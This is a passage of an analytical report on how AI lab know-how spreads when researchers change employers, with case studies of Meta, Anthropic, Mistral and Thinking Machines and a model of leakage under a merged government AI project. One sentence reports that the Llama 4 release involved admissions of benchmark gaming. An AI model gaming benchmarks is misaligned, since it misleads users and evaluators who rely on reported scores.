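The newsletter's writer presents these claims as unverified and notes that Chinese developers also do a lot of difficult engineering. The account also leaves much room for tacit knowledge. Its writer says good developers stand out by their ability to pick which data to train on and which tasks to prioritise, and companies hire people for that judgement. Even with borrowed data and published methods, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spent more compute on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI.

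### How fast know-how goes stale

Know-how about a particular technique can lose its value quickly. Someone leaving DeepSeek in January 2025 could have told a new employer about the unusually loose limit on each training step, which the first R1 paper left out. But outsiders found within about a hundred days that loosening the limit helped, so the secret was useful for a few months at most.

Know-how also gets built into tools. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine. Something similar happened with GRPO within two weeks of R1's release, when Hugging Face added it to its free software. The software's users still have to choose the practice problems, but they no longer need anyone who has written the algorithm.

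The same thing happens inside labs. In a video discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, Sam Altman asked the people who had trained GPT-4.5 how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, one of the researchers, guessed five to ten people. Much of what the original team had to discover had become routine, and some of it was presumably built into OpenAI's own software. A researcher who leaves without files loses access to that software, and may know how to use tools their new employer doesn't have.

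General judgement lasts longer, though not indefinitely, because AI methods change. A researcher whose experience was all in pretraining had less to offer in 2025, when more of the gains came from post-training, than in 2023. Weapons designers spend a decade acquiring their judgement, but it dates more slowly because the physics doesn't change.

The waiting-time model can show how this affects a researcher's value to a new employer. Suppose a researcher leaves a lab knowing a number of useful facts. Half are easy, and the new employer would find each of them without the researcher in two months on average. The other half are hard and would take 18 months each on average. On the day of departure, knowing a fact saves the employer ten months on average. If the researcher starts the new job six months later, the employer will already have found about 95% of the easy facts but only 28% of the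 hard ones. The number of facts the researcher can add has fallen by 62%, but the time they would save has fallen by only 35%, because the remaining facts are mostly the hard ones. A compulsory six-month break between jobs would therefore protect a lab less than one would expect from how quickly most of its secrets spread.

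## What followed when researchers changed labs

If know-how moves with people, a lab that hires a group of researchers from a stronger rival should improve faster than it would have without them. Several AI labs have hired this way since 2020, and several groups of departing researchers have founded companies. These moves are rough natural experiments, because companies tend to hire when they are also changing many other things.

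### Meta's summer of hiring

Meta made the largest of these moves. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception. VentureBeat mentions admissions of benchmark gaming, and Reuters (2025) reports that senior staff were leaving. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Meta spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer.

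Meta then recruited researchers from its competitors. The team that Mark Zuckerberg announced at the start of July included seven people from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic, according to Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*. Slightly later, DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 new scientists and engineers, ten of them from OpenAI. Meta hired Jack Rae, a technical lead for pretraining, from Google. Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on the original ChatGPT, became chief scientist of the new group, according to Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*.

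Some of the recruits had expertise that Meta lacked. Meta had no reasoning model, and in the memo introducing the team, Zuckerberg credited Trapit Bansal, who came from OpenAI, with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

Nine months later, on 8 April 2026, Meta released a reasoning model called Muse Spark. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta described it as the first product of a "ground-up overhaul". Meta had released three updates by September. The table compares Meta's models with their rivals on the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in August and early September 2026.

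| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | Meta | 14 |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Meta | 43 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Meta | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (August 2026) | Meta | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September 2026) | Meta | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 61 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 61 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 60 |

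Most of these scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and Llama 4's comes from its *Muse Glimmer* (2026). The April model's 43 is from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), published a day before a small scoring revision that added 2.7 points to Muse Spark 1.2 but moved most models by less than a point. Later revisions were much bigger. A stronger version of Muse Spark 1.3, available only to Meta's partners in September, scored 62 then, but Artificial Analysis has since rescored it at 37, so comparing scores from different months means little.

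On a second measure, Epoch AI's index, Llama 4 Maverick scored 134, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)*. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130. Llama 4 was therefore at most nine and a half months behind when it came out. Muse Spark scored 154, according to a secondary source, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index*. That is about level with Gemini 3 Pro, which was then less than five months old.

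SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that Meta claimed in September to have more or less caught up with the biggest labs. Meta released its next model family, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reported that the larger of the two models scored 56 on a newer version of the index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.

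Meta went from well behind to about level in some fourteen months, as one would expect if the new researchers brought a lot with them.

### What else changed at Meta

Part of the jump came from adopting a public technique, since Muse Spark is a reasoning model and Llama 4 Maverick wasn't. DeepSeek had published its recipe for R1 in January 2025, five months before Meta started hiring, so the idea was already available to Meta when Bansal arrived. He and the others may have helped Meta build the model faster. They may also have persuaded Meta to take the recipe seriously, which its previous team either hadn't done or hadn't done in time for Llama 4.

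The timing of the hires may also exaggerate their effect. Economists who evaluate job-training schemes call this problem Ashenfelter's dip. People often sign up for training after an unusually bad year, and their earnings would have recovered somewhat anyway, so a before-and-after comparison exaggerates the benefit. Meta started recruiting after Llama 4, its worst release. It had briefly matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024 without any of these recruits, and it might have recovered with its existing staff.

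Meta's reported capital spending also rose, from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion that year. Some of this pays for the computers that choose advertisements, but much of it goes to AI data centres. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million. If all 16 recruits had received that much, the total would be $1.6 billion, or about 2% of Meta's 2025 capital spending. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. In a post quoted in NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026), Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder a "much larger" class of models than Muse Spark. Compute can therefore explain more of the quality of Meta's later models than of its earlier ones.

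Compute can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had more chips than almost anyone when it made Llama 4. Meta also claims that its new methods reach Llama 4 Maverick's level of ability with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI has estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. At that rate a tenfold saving takes about 27 months, and Meta made it in twelve. This is Meta's own figure, and Llama 4 was probably inefficient for its date, so some of the saving may have come from adopting methods that were already published. But one would expect experienced researchers to bring better methods, which a company can't buy the way it buys chips.

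Meta also bought know-how through its deal with Scale AI, which had prepared training data for many of Meta's rivals. Google, then Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to stop using it after the deal. A supplier's staff can learn a lot about what a lab is training its models to do, even if no one leaves the lab.

The best comparison is with two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have far less money than Meta and aren't known to have raided OpenAI for staff. In early August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54. In September Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was one point behind Muse Spark 1.3. The comparison is imperfect. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and K3 looks better on this index than on Epoch AI's. Both companies also had good models in 2025, when Meta didn't, so Meta had further to climb. Still, they reached about the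 same level as Meta at about the same time without any known raid of that kind.

Axios reports that several of the most prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes early research problems and awkward internal politics in Wang's first year, and concludes that he had begun to get results. A new employer can therefore get much less from a hire than the hire knows, at least for the first year.

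### Companies that leavers founded

A start-up has no earlier models to compare with, but it does show how quickly people with inside knowledge can build models from scratch.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research there, and Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Few departures are likely to have taken more knowledge of one technique out of a lab. By December 2021 Anthropic was publishing experiments on a language model with 52 billion weights. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude to the public in March 2023.

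That was quick, but OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and settings before Brown left, so his knowledge could have sped up only the building of Anthropic's model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up with no founders from OpenAI, released a model with 178 billion weights in August 2021, four months before Anthropic described its smaller one. EleutherAI did not release its model with 20 billion weights until early 2022. If Brown and his colleagues saved Anthropic time, the effect probably shows in how good its models were for their size, which nobody has measured.

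Three researchers founded Mistral AI in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had helped write the 2022 paper on training smaller models with more text. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model. Five months after its founding, Mistral released a model with seven billion weights that, in the company's own tests, beat a Meta model almost twice the size. DeepSeek, with no known recruits from a frontier lab, was also founded in 2023 and released its first models that November, so releasing a model within five months may not be remarkable for a well-funded team when most of the methods were public.

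Mistral's later record suggests that a head start can be limited to one area. Its founders knew how to pretrain efficient models, but they had no special advantage when the field turned to reasoning, and Mistral was months behind even xAI and Anthropic.

Thinking Machines Lab is the strongest counterexample. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict. Its chief scientist was John Schulman, lead author on the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm from which DeepSeek derived GRPO. Investors put in $2 billion before the company had a product.

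Thinking Machines' first product, in October 2025, was Tinker, a service for customers to adapt existing models. The company released no language model of its own until Inkling in July 2026. Inkling scored 41, and Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) ranks it as the best American open-weight model of the time. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced that same month, scored 57 in the August list. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Thinking Machines called Inkling "not the strongest overall model available today". Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports that a smaller version scored 40 two weeks later. In November came Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model that scored 20 on the revised index, on which Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37.

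| Company | Founders came from | Raised before its first model | First language model | Time from founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | $124 million | 52 billion weights, December 2021 | Under a year |
| Mistral AI | DeepMind and Meta | €105 million | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 5 months |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 months |

The times aren't a ranking of the founders, because Inkling has 975 billion weights and a model needed far more work to be worth releasing in 2026 than in 2021. Thinking Machines also says it cares more about customisation than benchmark scores. The company lost Andrew Tulloch to Meta in 2025, and Luke Metz and its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, was reportedly going to OpenAI as well.

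Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. Schulman and his colleagues had helped invent modern post-training, but they still found a Chinese model's outputs worth using. Perhaps they could have done without them at greater cost, but their choice suggests that OpenAI's veterans didn't bring a complete recipe with them and that know-how doesn't replace data.

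Anthropic and Mistral are famous because they succeeded, so a fair sample must also include companies that haven't. Former DeepMind employees founded H Company in France, and three of its five co-founders left after it had raised $220 million. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, and it had released nothing when Verdict described it in or after January 2026. It may have good unreleased research, but on the public record, a typical well-funded group of departing researchers doesn't reach the frontier within two years.

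### The moves of 2026

In June 2026, Google lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and jointly led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Two years earlier, Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring Shazeer and part of his team back from Character.AI, the start-up he had founded.

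Jumper and Shazeer probably bring different knowledge to their new employers. The method that made Jumper famous was published in 2021, so Anthropic gets his judgement, plus whatever he knows of DeepMind's later, unpublished work. Shazeer would know about Gemini models that Google hadn't yet released. He is the closest public example of the kind of departure that ought to matter most, where someone leaves knowing current, unannounced results.

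It is too early to see an effect from Shazeer's move. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than three months after he announced it, leaving almost no time for his knowledge to influence the model. Google doesn't seem to have suffered either. Its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a revised Artificial Analysis index in late October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second when OpenAI released it in November. These models must have been well under way before June. Departing researchers spread knowledge more than they remove it, so the progress of the lab they left is weak evidence of whether its knowledge leaked.

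Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes what departing researchers offer beyond papers and code: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. Because colleagues tend to follow them, departures come in clusters, and a rival that hires one famous researcher may also gain several others who know different parts of the same system.

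### Non-compete clauses

How soon a researcher can join a rival depends partly on where they work. Non-compete clauses are void in California, where most American labs have their headquarters. British courts will enforce them if they go no further than the employer reasonably needs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, and six months for some who worked on Gemini, and paying them during that time. That November the British government opened a consultation on whether to limit or ban such clauses.

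A twelve-month wait would protect a lab more than a six-month wait, but less than twice as much. For the researcher whose knowledge was half easy facts and half hard ones, a twelve-month wait would cut the time the new lab saves by 54%, compared with 35% for six months. About half of the hard facts are still secret after a year.

In practice the protection is probably weaker, because Google also develops Gemini in California. A rival that can't hire the London engineer until next spring can try to hire a colleague in California who worked on the same model and isn't bound by the clause.

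Statisticians might still be able to roughly separate the effect of departures from that of the other routes by comparing places with different laws on non-compete clauses. Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, and economists who compared it with other states found that its inventors changed employers less often afterwards. An equivalent study of AI would test whether techniques known only in DeepMind's London office reach rivals later than those known in California. Nobody has published one, and outsiders would struggle to find out which techniques belong in which group.

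### Lawsuits and leaks

Trade-secret suits give the plaintiff's account of what departing employees took, which a court may never confirm. xAI has brought the best-known ones. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. In September xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI had poached its staff to get source code and xAI's methods for opening data centres quickly. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had described what its former employees did but no misconduct by OpenAI, and allowed xAI to file a revised complaint. At that point no court had found that OpenAI had used any of xAI's material.

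Apple is also suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. If that is true, some of the leakage through hiring happens during interviews, and candidates who don't change jobs can leak as much as those who do.

These cases are mostly about files and specific disclosures, because plaintiffs can prove those. California courts won't stop someone from taking a job merely because they will inevitably use what they remember. The suits therefore cover theft by departing employees and provide almost no evidence about the larger number who take only their experience. The leak is probably common and mundane, so a count of lawsuits would make it look rarer and more dramatic than it is.

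Some leaks don't involve a new employer. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They worked on safety and had allegedly given confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. OpenAI hasn't said what kind of material it was. It had dismissed two others over alleged leaks in April 2024, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has said that what he shared was a safety document.

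A safety document is probably of little use to a rival that wants to train a better model. But these researchers had access to inside information, passed some of it on while still employed, and left only after OpenAI found out. Leaks of this kind, like gossip, are separate from departures, and forbidding resignations would not stop them.

### People and chips together

Every company in these cases that hired heavily from frontier labs was also raising or spending a great deal of money. Researchers go where they can run experiments, and Axios lists access to computing power among their main reasons for moving. Investors also finance companies because of who works there. Comparing labs that hire from frontier labs with labs that don't will therefore mostly mean comparing rich labs with poorer ones.

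The effects of hiring and buying chips also depend on each other, which makes it hard to say how much of a gain belongs to each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company in Meta's position would need 30 months to reach the frontier with its old staff and budget, 26 if it only hired, 22 if it only bought chips and 14 if it did both. The recruits would save four months at the old budget and eight at the new one, and both figures are correct. Marginal leakage therefore depends on the company as well as the researcher, and the same person helps a rival more if it has a large data centre.

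The cases fit this pattern loosely. Thinking Machines had the people and, by the standards of 2026, modest funds, and it reached the middle of the rankings in 17 months. Meta had the chips in early 2025 and produced Llama 4. Once it had the people too, it got close to the top. The Chinese developers don't fit, since they got close with fewer chips and no known group of recruits from the American labs. But they did have experienced researchers, most of whom they had trained themselves. Perhaps a lab needs a certain amount of experience, and its source matters little. If so, hiring from a rival saves the years it takes to build an experienced team, and is much less useful to a company that already has one.

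Even the most expensive hiring campaign on record took nine months to produce a first model and more than a year to bring Meta level with its rivals. So hiring a lab's researchers doesn't quickly put a company in that lab's position. Estimates that the hires sped Meta up by anywhere from nothing to about a year are all consistent with the record.

In nearly every case, too, the main idea was already public when the researcher moved. Brown left OpenAI after the GPT-3 paper, Mensch left DeepMind after his own paper, and Bansal reached Meta months after the R1 recipe came out. These moves therefore test how much a researcher adds to building something when the main idea is already known. The public record contains almost no cases of someone leaving with an idea that no rival had heard of. That would be true even if such departures were common, because neither employer has any reason to announce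 them.

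## Estimating the leak from a forced merger of labs

A forced merger could make it common for researchers to leave with ideas unknown to rivals, because the merged labs might stop announcing what they have. The short lags on record before rivals caught up all come from years in which labs announced results, sold access to their models and competed with each other, and a merger could end all of that. Anyone who argues that departures would give away little because rivals catch up within months assumes that rivals would catch up as quickly after the merger.

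Whether they would depends on the kind of merger. In an open merger, the single supervised body would go on publishing and selling access to its models, roughly as the labs do now. In a closed merger, it would publish nothing and keep its new models for the government.

Supporters of a merger want different kinds. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program", according to Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. A programme on that model would presumably be closed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to oligarchs controlling such a dangerous technology, and a merger on those grounds could be open or closed. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is leading policy astray, and quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release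 of a general-purpose model. Public release is one of the main ways rivals learn what is possible, and a closed merger would cut it off.

### What a merger would do to each route

Leading labs had stopped publishing most of their advances by 2024, according to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* that argues labs should guard their methods like military secrets. Much of what follower labs read now comes from other followers, such as DeepSeek's published recipe for R1. DeepSeek could keep publishing after a closed American merger, but only what it had worked out for itself. People would probably gossip less too. Aschenbrenner describes people in San Francisco talking about their labs' methods at parties, and they would be more careful if the government could imprison them for it.

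Follower labs also learn from product announcements, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's announcement of o1. After a closed merger, outsiders would not see such announcements, but a researcher who left could tell them the main points in two sentences.

A closed merger would also end the distillation of new models, though followers could still train on the outputs of older ones. An open merger might gradually close too. Forethought points out that competition gives several labs a strong reason to sell their best models, which a single project would lack. A later government could also reverse any rule requiring the project to sell access.

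A merger's effect on independent discovery is harder to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are most likely to rediscover each other's techniques, and a merger would combine them. The remaining followers would mostly be Chinese companies with fewer chips, and American start-ups if the government let them train models. These followers also build on earlier American publications, as DeepSeek did, so a long period without new ones would leave them less to build on. But Forethought expects a merger to prompt China to speed up.

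The table below gives the average wait, in months, for a technique to reach a particular follower. Theft could become harder or more frequent, so it stays constant in the table. The figures for the separate routes are invented and chosen to add up to round totals.

| Route | Labs as now | Open merger | Closed merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and gossip | 12 | 18 | never |
| Inference from announcements and products | 6 | 9 | never |
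| Distillation | 36 | 36 | never |
| Independent discovery | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Theft | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| All of these together | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| With departures, which alone would take 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Time that departures save | 1 | 1.6 | 13.5 |
| How often a departure comes first | 33% | 40% | 75% |

In the open merger, publication and inference are somewhat slower because one developer announces less than several competing ones, so departures add a little more to the leak than they do today. In the closed merger, the same people leaving at the same rate save a follower 13.5 months instead of one month.

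Forethought also describes an intermediate design, in which the central project does only pretraining and safety testing. It then shares models slightly behind its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. Post-training techniques, the source of much recent progress, would keep spreading roughly as they do now. The closed column would apply to pretraining techniques, so a departing pretraining specialist would leak much more than a departing post-training specialist.

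### How far the result depends on the numbers

With departures, a follower now waits two months and would wait 4.5 after a closed merger. If no researchers left, it would wait 18 months after the merger. Departures therefore reduce the time the government could gain through secrecy from 16 months to 2.5.

This affects whether the security measures are worth the slowdown they cause. Aschenbrenner argues that America would be better off keeping its secrets, even if strict security made its research 10% slower. At that speed, a project would lose about 1.2 months of its lead over an independent rival every year. The slowdown would use up the 2.5 months in about two years if departures continued as before, but it would take 13 years if the project could stop them altogether.

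The 18-month figure is the top of Ben Cottier's range for GPT-3. With his central guess of six months instead, departures would save three months.

The number of people who leave matters less than one might expect. The next table varies how many months a leak through departures alone would take, so that the number of useful departures doubles with each row.

| Wait through departures alone | Time saved, labs as now | Time saved, closed merger | Follower's wait, closed merger |
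|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 2.6 |

In the closed merger, the first few people to leave account for most of the time a follower saves. With a quarter as many departures as in the main example, a follower would still save 7.7 months. The government would have to cut departures by a factor of about 51 to reduce the saving to today's one month.

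Departures could also cancel the benefit of closing if they rose to about 2.7 times the present rate. They alone would then bring a technique to a follower in 2.25 months instead of six, and with other routes included the follower would wait two months, as it does now. A closed merger would push the departure rate up, because companies that could no longer read about a technique would pay more to hire people who knew it.

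Gossip that survived the closure would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If a technique would take 36 months to arrive through that gossip alone, it would take 12 months through the other routes combined, and departures would save eight months.

### Rivals who would find out anyway

Departures matter little if strong developers abroad keep making the same discoveries independently. The table below gives times in months for a closed merger, with theft and departures unchanged.

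| Independent discovery alone | All routes except departures | With departures | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 18 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

In the bottom row, departures save less after a closed merger than they do today in the main example, so the original claim can still hold after closure if followers are good enough. The evidence from reasoning models gives that view some support, since DeepSeek and Moonshot published nearly the same recipe on the same day, but OpenAI had told them where to look. GPT-5.5's quick match of Claude Mythos Preview on a hacking test is better evidence of parallel discovery, but OpenAI would be inside the merger.

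Aschenbrenner gives a wartime example of a rival that failed to reproduce an unpublished result. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, found it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and agreed not to publish. Early the next year Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg and got it wrong. He had no published figure to check it against, and the German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. Anyone who had left Fermi's group for Heidelberg could have corrected the error just by reporting Fermi's result. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered, because the German project was also small and poorly funded.

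Some people expect secrecy to fail whatever the government does. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China has fully penetrated the American labs and downloads their research and code every night. If a follower took a month on average to steal each technique, departures would save it only about four days, under a closed merger or any other arrangement. A merger would need to stop the theft before resignations became a concern.

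Theft does happen. An American indictment alleges that a Google engineer copied confidential AI files into a notes program, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account without setting off an alarm. But Andreessen's version, in which OpenAI's code is copied nightly, fits badly with the effort that DeepSeek and Chinese university teams put into tree search and step-by-step scoring. With the code, they would have known whether those methods were worth pursuing. Intelligence services might have had the code and kept it from the companies, but then it would not have helped the companies.

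### Who would leave, and where they would go

The model treats everyone who leaves as equally likely to reach a follower, but where people go depends partly on why they left. PJ Media's *AI Companies and Designers Begging the Government* (2026) reproduces the post in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, and he left the industry because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He probably knows more than most people about how two frontier labs train their models, and no follower has gained from it. If half of those who left after a merger also left the industry, departures alone would take 12 months instead of six, and the saving would fall from 13.5 months to 10.8. Coxon also thinks only the government can slow the race, so he might have stayed if a merger had slowed it.

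Other researchers would leave because the government was in charge. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had quit for a similar reason earlier in October 2026. People with these objections seem unlikely to join a weapons programme elsewhere. They might go to a university or an open-weight developer, where anything they published would reach every follower at once.

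Money is another reason to move. Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Meta have offered researchers large stock grants that can sometimes be turned into cash within months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed selling shares to the public. A merger that cancelled employees' shares would remove much of their reason to stay, while one that bought them out would make many researchers rich enough to leave.

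Pay after the merger also matters. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. It thinks this difference is part of the reason most Chinese researchers who come to American institutions stay. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, so a project that used it would lose most of this advantage. The project could pay more by employing people through contractors, as the nuclear weapons laboratories do.

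A project with the extreme vetting and security clearances that Aschenbrenner wants might force out foreign researchers who had wanted to stay, because American clearances normally require citizenship. Some of them would go home. The United States has done this before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

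An American start-up would probably gain little from hiring researchers who left the merged lab. If the government monopolised computing power, as Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Defense Production Act might allow, a new company could have the best people in the field and still be unable to train models. The leak would then go mainly to developers abroad. If a coalition of democracies backed the merger, as Aschenbrenner predicts, there would also be fewer foreign developers to leak to. Most of those remaining would be in China, and many researchers who would move to a rival in San Francisco would refuse to go there.

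### What they would know

A merger could also give each person more to take away. Today, someone leaving OpenAI knows OpenAI's methods. After a year in a merged project, they might also know Google's and Anthropic's. Suppose three labs of equal size pooled everything, so that three times as many people knew each technique, and people left at the same rate as before. Departures alone would then bring a technique to a follower in two months instead of six. Even after a closed merger, the follower would wait 1.8 months, slightly less than it does today.

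The usual remedy is to give people access only to the techniques they need for their work. Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of people across the labs have access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens need the key implementation details of any one breakthrough. If restricting access cut the number of people who knew each technique to a twentieth, and they were no more likely to leave than anyone else, departures would save a follower about 2.3 months instead of 13.5, without anyone being forced to stay.

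Aschenbrenner concedes that more people need to know the basic idea behind a breakthrough than its details. A divided project would therefore protect the details, which shorten a follower's build time, more reliably than the idea, which lets the follower start building. He also compares AI secrets to those of quantitative trading firms, where an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage. These firms still keep their secrets, which he takes as a sign that labs could too. But many trading firms also pay departing employees to stay out of the market for months, and California won't enforce a contract clause that requires this.

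A closed project could make its staff harder for recruiters to find. Aschenbrenner has heard from friends that ByteDance emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs. A project that published no papers would give recruiters no new author lists, though they could still use the existing ones.

Many people leaving at once would have a different effect from people leaving gradually. A group that resigned on the day of the merger would take everything the labs then had, including unannounced results, but nothing the project discovered afterwards. The effect would also depend heavily on whether the group stayed together. Suppose a follower lacks ten techniques, each of which would take 18 months on average to reach it by other routes. It would need about 53 months to get them all. Ten people who each knew a different technique could save it all of that time by joining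 it together. If they instead joined ten such companies, one each, every company would save less than two months.

### Keeping people in

American law gives a merged project little help in keeping its staff. Mondaq's *Tools Of The Trade (Secrets)* explains that under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't stop someone from taking a job and must base any employment conditions on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows". In 2025 California also voided most contract terms that make employees pay if they leave early, which would include the repayment terms of many retention bonuses. According to Mondaq's *California’s Non-Compete Ban (And The Apple v. OpenAI Feud) Are Reshaping Competition*, the state treats a non-compete clause as void wherever the employee signed it. Without new legislation, the project couldn't stop a researcher in San Francisco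 from accepting an offer from Paris.

A government could classify the work, which would make disclosing it a crime. That would deter people from passing on specific secrets but would do little to stop them from using their judgement in any new job.

Enforced waiting would also protect a closed project less than it protects a lab today. If other routes take three months on average to leak a secret, they will have leaked about 98% of a departing researcher's secrets by the end of a year off work. If they take 18 months, they will have leaked 49%, and the rest will still be valuable to rivals.

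Restrictions on leaving may cause people to leave. IBTimes UK reports that some DeepMind staff in Britain found a clause in their contracts that bars them from criticising Google for life, and that dozens joined an internal discussion of it. Google said it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. If a mere ban on criticism caused that much trouble, a plan for "reduced freedoms to leave" would give researchers good reason to resign before it took effect. To avoid this, a government would have to impose the restrictions with very little warning, and would then be running a project full of people who resented them.

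An unnamed OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This remark seems to be the nearest thing to a retention policy in the 2026 debate. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports it and describes the influence these researchers have. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They complicated Anthropic's attempt to make a deal with the Pentagon, and more than 1,000 employees of the leading labs backed a petition for pacing the frontier. Curi concludes that any deal the companies make with the government must also satisfy their top scientists.

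The number of departures therefore depends on the purpose of the merger. Researchers who signed the petition might stay in a project that promised to go slowly. A project meant to race China would lose more of them, and is also the most likely to be closed.

### What the saved months are worth

Aschenbrenner thinks that keeping algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to the United States as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He bases this on a trend in which better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of 3.2, each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold one takes four, though he expects further gains on top of the trend, which would shorten both. At the same rate, the 13.5 months that departures save in a closed merger are equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, and the one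 month they save today is equivalent to having about 10% more.

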